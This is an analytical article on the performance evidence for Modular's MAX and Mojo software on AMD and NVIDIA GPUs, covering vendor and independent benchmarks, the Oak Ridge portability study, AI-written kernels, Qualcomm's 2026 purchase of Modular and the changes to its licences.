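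Later tests give an idea of its size. In 2026, the testing firm Signal65 ran vLLM on both chips in eight-GPU servers, with like-for-like software configurations and MI355Xs supplied by TensorWave. The executive summary of its *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026) gives the MI355X a median of 1.27 times the B200's throughput on Qwen3-Next-80B but only 0.86 times on Kimi K2.6. To match vLLM on the B200, a program on the MI355X could be 21% slower than vLLM on the same chip for a model like Qwen3-Next-80B, but would have to be 16% faster for one like Kimi K2.6.

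The ratio also depends on how many users share the chip. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.6 B200 vs MI355X* shows that the B200 has three times the MI355X's throughput per chip at the busiest of three settings, while the MI355X leads by 6% at the setting with the fastest response for each user. These tests used later software than Modular's, and SemiAnalysis also includes serving programs other than vLLM, so neither source gives the missing ratio for September 2025. But they show that the difference between the chips can account for a large part of such a result, and that either chip can be ahead.

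A buyer might reply that only the final speed matters, in which case the B200 should run the best software available for it. vLLM was a doubtful choice by that standard. Around that time, its developers and NVIDIA were still tuning it for Blackwell, an effort that took months and more than a hundred code changes. In February 2026, SemiAnalysis still found NVIDIA's own TensorRT-LLM well ahead. The MI355X could compete with the B200 on cost when both ran SGLang, another open-source program, but not when the B200 ran TensorRT-LLM. Modular also advertised "industry-leading" performance for MAX on the B200 in the same August 2025 release. For its customers, the relevant choice was between running MAX on the MI355X and running it on the B200.

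Modular said that anyone who doubted the results could repeat the tests on both chips with its public benchmark script and containers. This was an improvement on the June announcement, whose percentages readers had to take on trust. But few people who doubt the results own an MI355X, and anyone who runs the script still has to choose vLLM's version and settings.

In the release, Modular also said it had raised throughput by a factor of 2.5 for a customer, Inworld, which makes a text-to-speech model, and produced the first audio 3.3 times sooner. It did not name the software Inworld had used before. These results show that a company with a demanding product found MAX useful, but they don't show how MAX compares with vLLM.

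### Results on newer models in 2026

In 2026 Modular moved on to newer models and image generation. Its language-model comparisons were all on the B200, and only the image results included a speed comparison on AMD hardware.

| Model | Chip | Baseline | Result for MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2, March | B200 | Diffusers with torch.compile | 3.4 to 4.1 times faster |
| FLUX.2, March | MI355X | torch.compile | 1.25 times faster |
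| Gemma 4, April | B200 | vLLM 0.18.2rc1.dev73 | 15% faster |
| Kimi K2.5, one kernel | B200 | FlashInfer | Faster on all tested shapes |
| FLUX.2, 1024 × 1024, later page | B200 | torch.compile | 7.0 times faster |
| FLUX.2, 1024 × 1024, later page | MI355X | torch.compile | 3.2 times faster |

The Gemma 4 result came on the day Google released the model. In *Day Zero Launch* (2026), Modular promised the "fastest performance" on both NVIDIA and AMD, but it compared speeds only on the B200. For the MI355X it gave accuracy scores, which were close to those on the B200. These show that the AMD version worked correctly, but not how fast it ran. The vLLM version was a development build supplied for the launch, so the 15% figure applies to the first day of support and may have changed quickly.

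Mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K2.5 need many small matrix multiplications at once. Modular's kernel for these, in NVIDIA's 4-bit format, beat the one in FlashInfer, a widely used kernel library, on every shape tested. The release notes do not give the margin. *The Modular Platform* (Dakkak, 2026), a set of conference slides, also lists a comparison with vLLM for the whole model. Another customer in the slides, the healthcare company Hippocratic, cut its average response time by 22% after switching to MAX from unnamed software.

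The image results have the largest gains and the most problems. FLUX.2 is an image model from Black Forest Labs, Diffusers is a standard Python library for running such models, and torch.compile is PyTorch's built-in compiler. Neither Diffusers nor torch.compile is a serving program tuned for speed like vLLM, so a fourfold lead over them is less impressive than it looks next to the 15% for Gemma.

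In the March announcement, Modular (2026) also said that MAX took only 4% longer on the MI355X than on the B200. That does not fit its other figures. If MAX was about four times faster than torch.compile on the B200 and 1.25 times faster on the MI355X, torch.compile must have run about three times as fast on AMD's chip as on NVIDIA's. More likely, the tests used different settings or something was wrong with the B200 baseline.

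A later product page, Modular's *FLUX.2 Inference*, reports that MAX generates a 1024 × 1024 image in 1.87 seconds on the B200 and 3.93 seconds on the MI355X, 2.1 times as long. In March, Modular had estimated a cost saving of 25% on AMD, which is plausible if the MI355X rents for 70% to 80% of the B200's price and is only 4% slower. The later page puts AMD's price advantage at 25% to 40%. Even at 40%, an image that takes 2.1 times as long costs about 26% more in GPU time. Yet the same page lists $0.009 per image on AMD and $0.011 on NVIDIA, licence included. These times and prices are consistent only if Modular pays less than half as much for the MI355X, or if the chip catches up when it handles several images at once, and Modular mentions neither.

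In June 2026 Modular offered MiniMax M3 on its cloud service on the day the model was released. Modular's *Day Zero* (2026) explains the model's attention kernel in detail but does not compare its speed with that of other software. Artificial Analysis later ranked ten companies that serve the model, and Modular was not among the three fastest at completing a task. The companies use different number formats and may use different chips, so the ranking is more a test of their services than of MAX.

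## Outside tests, AI-written kernels and the sale to Qualcomm, September 2025 to December 2026

Most of the evidence for Mojo's speed comes from Modular. The most thorough outside test comes from the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the University of Tennessee. *Mojo: MLIR-Based Performance-Portable HPC Science Kernels on GPUs for the Python Ecosystem* (Godoy, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2025) compares four scientific kernels rewritten in Mojo with CUDA versions on NVIDIA's H100 and HIP versions on AMD's MI300A, a relative of the MI300X that combines a GPU and a CPU.

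They ran the same Mojo code on both chips, so the study directly tests Lattner's condition that one code base should serve both. They did not tune the code for either GPU and mostly copied the thread settings from the existing CUDA and HIP programs. They ran each case at least 100 times and discarded the first step.

| Kernel | What limits its speed | Mojo's speed relative to CUDA, H100 | Mojo's speed relative to HIP, MI300A |
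|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-point stencil | Memory | 82% to 87% | 100% |
| BabelStream, four simple operations | Memory | 101% to 102% | 100% |
| BabelStream, Dot | Memory | 78% | 100% |
| miniBUDE | Arithmetic | 59% to 82% | 38% |
| Hartree-Fock, 64 to 256 atoms | Arithmetic and atomic operations | 233% to 252% | Under 1% |
| Hartree-Fock, 1,024 atoms | Arithmetic and atomic operations | About 2% | No Mojo result |

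### Where portable code kept up

A seven-point stencil updates each cell of a three-dimensional grid using the values of that cell and its six neighbours, as in a simulation of spreading heat. Mojo ran this stencil as fast as HIP on the MI300A. On the H100, it reached 82% of CUDA's speed with 32-bit numbers and 87% with 64-bit numbers.

Godoy and colleagues used NVIDIA's profiler to look for the cause. Both versions read seven values and wrote one for each cell, as they should, but Mojo used more registers (the small stores next to the arithmetic units). It used 24 per thread against CUDA's 21 in the 64-bit case, and 26 against 20 in the 32-bit case. CUDA's compiler managed the registers and nearby caches better. Because the problem is in the compiler's output, Modular could fix it without asking programmers to change their code.

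BabelStream measures how fast a GPU can move large arrays, which in this test held 33.5 million numbers each. Mojo was 1% to 2% faster than CUDA at copying, scaling and adding arrays, and level with HIP. It fell behind only on Dot, which multiplies two arrays element by element and sums the results, so the threads have to combine their partial sums in fast memory. Mojo took 0.215 milliseconds on Dot, compared with 0.168 for CUDA.

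The CUDA version of Dot sets its thread layout based on the number of processors on the NVIDIA chip. Godoy and colleagues deliberately kept such chip-specific choices out of the Mojo version, so portability may explain at least part of the 22% loss on Dot. A Mojo programmer could add a special case for NVIDIA, but each one reduces the amount of code that the two chips share.

These memory-bound results are the study's most relevant to language models, because decode also spends most of its time reading memory. They make it plausible that simple Mojo code can use most of either chip's bandwidth.

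### The missing fast-math option

miniBUDE is a small version of a program that predicts how a drug molecule fits a protein. It does far more arithmetic per number read than the stencil does, and this is where Mojo's results got worse. In the two configurations that the study scored, Mojo reached 82% and 59% of CUDA's speed on the H100. It reached 38% of HIP's speed in both on the MI300A.

CUDA and HIP compilers have a fast-math option that trades a little accuracy for speed, for example by reordering additions or replacing an exact division with a quicker approximation. Mojo had no such option at the time. On the H100, Mojo was generally faster than CUDA without fast-math and slower than CUDA with it, so the missing option could explain most of the gap there.

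Fast-math cannot explain the whole gap on AMD's chip, because Mojo was slower than HIP even with fast-math turned off. Godoy and colleagues expected further optimisation to help, but they did not identify the other causes. The 38% figure is a poor result for a language whose selling point is equal treatment of both makers' chips.

### Hartree-Fock and a misleading average

Hartree-Fock is a method for approximating the behaviour of electrons in atoms and molecules. In the study's kernel, many threads add their results to the same entries of a matrix. If two threads read an entry, add to it and write it back at the same time, one addition is lost. An atomic operation prevents this by making each update indivisible, so the threads sometimes have to wait for one another.

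At 256 atoms, Mojo took 187 milliseconds on the H100 and CUDA took 472. On the MI300A, Mojo took 25,266 milliseconds, 142 times as long as HIP's 178. Godoy and colleagues did not establish the cause but suspected a corner case in the language. Such a gap can arise when a compiler replaces the chip's own atomic instruction with a loop that keeps retrying the update.

Mojo also had trouble on NVIDIA's H100. Moving from 256 to 1,024 atoms, with a more detailed description of each atom, increased CUDA's time 5.6-fold, to 2.7 seconds, and Mojo's 787-fold, to 147 seconds.

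Yet Mojo's overall portability score for Hartree-Fock is 0.92, where 1 means level with the vendors' own tools. The score is an arithmetic mean of relative speeds. The H100 results average 1.85 and the MI300A results 0.008, and the midpoint between them is close to the published score. The 256-atom case alone shows how much the choice of average matters:

```
relative speed on H100:    472 / 187    = 2.52
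relative speed on MI300A:  178 / 25,266 = 0.007

arithmetic mean:  (2.52 + 0.007) / 2              = 1.26
harmonic mean:    2 / (187/472 + 25,266/178)      = 0.014
```

Mojo is 26% faster than the vendors' tools by the arithmetic mean, but runs at 1.4% of their speed by the harmonic mean, which averages relative running times and then inverts the result. The harmonic mean better reflects the experience of someone who has to run the program on both chips. Godoy and colleagues warn that the 0.92 figure can mislead, because a gain on one chip cancels a loss on the other. The same caution applies to any single number for performance portability, including one from Modular.

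### What the Oak Ridge results leave open

Godoy and colleagues did not test MAX, language-model serving or the matrix units that do most of a language model's arithmetic. Their baselines were ordinary CUDA and HIP programs, which are easier to match than cuBLAS or hipBLASLt. The results therefore neither confirm nor contradict Modular's matmul figures. Modular's engineers had tuned their matmul kernels for each chip, whereas the Oak Ridge code shows the performance a scientist might get from a straightforward port.

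The study also found a drawback in Mojo's design, which fixes array sizes and layouts before a program runs. Many scientific programs determine those sizes only while running, for example when a simulation refines its grid around a shock wave.

The tests used a nightly build of Mojo from 25 June 2025, two weeks after Modular announced general support for AMD's data-centre GPUs. Mojo reached version 1.0 in August 2026, so the weak AMD results may be out of date. Later versions may have added fast-math or fixed the atomic operations. The code is public and most cases run in seconds, so repeating the tests on Mojo 1.0 would take little work.

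### Independent evidence on MAX

There has been much less outside testing of MAX as a serving program. The two most obvious public benchmarks to check, MLPerf and InferenceX, do not appear to have published a comparison of MAX with vLLM. Companies submit results to MLPerf under common rules. SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, whose original name, InferenceMAX, has nothing to do with Modular's product. The SemiAnalysis results described earlier used vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM as serving programs.

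That leaves the two small tests from 2025, in which Vast.ai measured a lead for MAX and a forum user measured a larger lead for vLLM. Vast.ai rents out GPUs, so an article about either program could bring it customers.

Some apparent confirmations repeat published figures. *Mojo: A Promising Tool for Scalable Financial AI Efficiency* (2026) cites 4.5 times the throughput of PyTorch with Hugging Face's library for a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100. Its language-model result is a projection from published benchmarks, with no new GPU test against CUDA. The baseline is also weak, since companies with many users would normally choose a dedicated serving program such as vLLM.

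Modular now sells cloud capacity itself, which gives outsiders another way to measure its software. According to Modular, its service handled traffic from the model marketplace OpenRouter for several months under the name ModelRun, and ranked at or near the top for latency and throughput. It also runs MiniMax M3 for the model's maker at billions of tokens per minute. Having such a customer is good evidence that MAX can handle heavy production traffic. The OpenRouter rankings are weaker evidence of a speed advantage, because they have the same limits as Artificial Analysis' less favourable ranking for M3 and depend on how heavily each provider loads its machines.

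### Kernels written by AI

Lattner's argument is based on the assumption that writing separate kernels for every chip takes too much skilled labour. AI models that write kernels could weaken that assumption. Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview got prompt processing working for one model on AMD's MI355X in about three days.

Anthropic's task differed from that of the two Modular engineers who ported MAX to the same chip in two weeks. Modular started with working software for AMD's earlier chips and ended with a server that handled both prefill (processing prompts) and decode (generating answers). Anthropic's figure covers only prefill for a single model. Decode has different bottlenecks, and a company that wants to serve many models has to repeat or extend the work. Anthropic also sells the model whose ability the example demonstrates.

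Even so, three days is short enough to matter, because if an AI model can produce fast code for each new chip, a customer may be able to leave CUDA without adopting a portable language. The customer would then have to test and update several sets of kernels, which is the fragmentation that Lattner wanted to end. But fragmentation is a problem mainly because of the labour it requires, and AI reduces that labour too.

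Modular can use the same tools. When it announced the new licence for MAX in October 2026, Modular said it was building "agentic infrastructure", meaning AI agents that help with development. An agent that writes Mojo can start from existing libraries and change only the parts that depend on the chip. Anthropic's example does not compare this approach with asking for native AMD code, so it does not show which works better.

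### Qualcomm buys Modular

Qualcomm, best known for the processors in Android phones, announced the purchase of Modular on 24 June 2026 and completed it on 29 July. Peddie (2026) puts the price at roughly $3.1 billion to $3.9 billion in stock, and Sweezy puts it at $3.9 billion. Lattner became Qualcomm's executive vice president of advanced AI software and platforms.

In *Qualcomm to Acquire Modular*, Qualcomm (2026) gave reasons for the purchase that may conflict. It wanted a software layer that works on any maker's chips, so that customers can mix hardware. It also expected "optimal day-zero performance on new Qualcomm Technologies AI hardware", meaning full speed from the day a chip launches. If engineers are scarce, work on a Qualcomm launch will compete with work on a new AMD or NVIDIA chip.

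Lattner had himself warned about these incentives, and he now runs a portable software project inside a chip maker.

Users raised the point within hours of the announcement. In Modular's forum thread on the sale, one wrote that the announcement did nothing to calm fears of a "rug-pull", in which a company attracts developers with promises of openness and later withdraws them. He trusted Lattner, but noted that Qualcomm answers to its investors and is not bound by Lattner's promises. He doubted that Qualcomm, with its large patent business, would keep a permissive licence on valuable technology, or that as a chip maker it would avoid favouring its own hardware. He wanted an independent foundation to own Mojo, as one owns the language Rust.

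Other users defended the sale. One replied that developing a language costs money and that Swift, React and PyTorch had all grown inside large companies. The critic answered that React and PyTorch had since moved to independent foundations, while Swift, which Apple still controls, had spread less widely. He admitted that the comparison was loose, because many other things affect a language's popularity. Still, Modular's users had no control over the project if its owner changed course.

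Modular's licence treated NVIDIA's hardware differently from other makers' chips, and in the thread *Open Source even after Qualcomm takeover?*, Kausch worried that this would become "weird" once MAX supported Qualcomm's chips. Modular replied in both threads that it would still open-source Mojo that year.

### What the licences permit

The old terms fit poorly with Modular's promise of freedom from NVIDIA. A reply in *How much does it cost to use Modlar products?* explains that commercial users could run MAX on any number of CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs without paying. On all other hardware, the free limit was eight devices, about one server. A company that moved a large service from NVIDIA to AMD would have needed a new agreement with Modular. The terms also barred users from selling access to AI models through MAX or Mojo, mainly to protect Modular's own business. In *MojoLang and MAX Open Source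 & Licensing Clarification*, another user asked why the licence did not treat all supported hardware alike.

An earlier version of Modular's *MAX & Mojo Community License* placed further restrictions on the parts of MAX that developers could include in their own applications. It prohibited developers from modifying or reverse-engineering those parts, and allowed the applications to run only on hardware that MAX expressly supported.

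Modular removed the device restrictions in August 2026 and released more of its source code in two steps:

| Software | Licence | What users may do |
|---|---|---|
| Mojo's compiler, tools and standard library | Apache 2.0 with LLVM exceptions; compiler opened 18 August 2026 | Use, change and redistribute it, including in closed commercial products |
| MAX's kernel library | Apache 2.0; opened in 2025 | The same, under Apache's ordinary terms |
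| MAX's graph compiler, runtime and hardware back ends | MAX License, 22 October 2026 | Read and change the source, and build and sell products with it without fees or royalties |

The LLVM exceptions make it easier to distribute compiled programs. As FOSS Force explains, developers who compile a program with Mojo do not have to release it under an open-source licence. Apache 2.0 also addresses part of the concern about patents, because contributors grant users the patent rights needed to use their contributions. Qualcomm could choose different terms for future versions, but it could not withdraw the licence for versions already released.

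According to Modular's *Mojo🔥 is now open source!*, developers who customised MAX's kernels or models after the August release still needed a compiler prebuilt by Modular. The October release added the missing source code, including the back ends that produce instructions for CPUs and GPUs.

The MAX License is nevertheless "source available", meaning that anyone may read the code but the licence is not a standard open-source one. Modular wrote it partly to prevent fragmentation, in which every hardware maker develops its own incompatible version of MAX. The fear is reasonable, since Lattner blames fragmentation for the failures of OpenCL and TVM. But the right to make a separate version is also the users' main protection if Qualcomm neglects its competitors' chips. Mojo's licence almost certainly gives them that protection, but MAX's owner has a declared interest in discouraging separate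 versions.

### The promise of neutrality

In August, Modular promised to keep supporting and optimising for hardware that competes directly with Qualcomm's. Its list of supported chips had grown to include Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 and Dragonfly accelerators, though none of these was in production on Modular's cloud yet. Modular claimed a more than tenfold saving in engineering effort, but did not explain how it measured the usual effort.

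A few engineers at HTEC, an outside engineering company, did most of the TPU work in a few months, with help from Modular's staff. If outsiders can add support for a chip, that support depends less on Qualcomm's priorities. The TPU work still took much longer than the two weeks for the MI355X, as one would expect for a chip that is not a GPU.

Qualcomm's commercial interests also make the promise more credible, at least for now. It sells few data-centre AI chips, and CUDA keeps customers from considering them, so Qualcomm gains if developers write portable code, even when that code first runs on AMD's or NVIDIA's chips. This incentive would weaken if Qualcomm's accelerators sold well, because good support for AMD would then help a direct rival. That possibility gives AMD a reason to be wary of relying on MAX, and it can keep working on vLLM.

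Lattner repeated the message of neutrality at Qualcomm's Snapdragon Summit on 23 September. He said the software supported chips from six major makers and that developers should be free to choose the best hardware for each use, Ahn (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24. At the same event, Qualcomm said it was extending the software to its Snapdragon chips for PCs and other devices. This extension is a large new task that serves Qualcomm's own products.

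Modular's proposed safeguard is an alliance of chip makers, cloud companies and model developers. In October it still planned to launch the alliance within a few months. Members would help integrate MAX with their hardware and have a say in MAX's direction. Modular's website advertises the programme as "LLVM, but for AI", although LLVM is supported by an independent non-profit foundation, while Modular is owned by Qualcomm. The alliance could therefore give AMD a say in decisions about MAX but leave Qualcomm able to overrule it.
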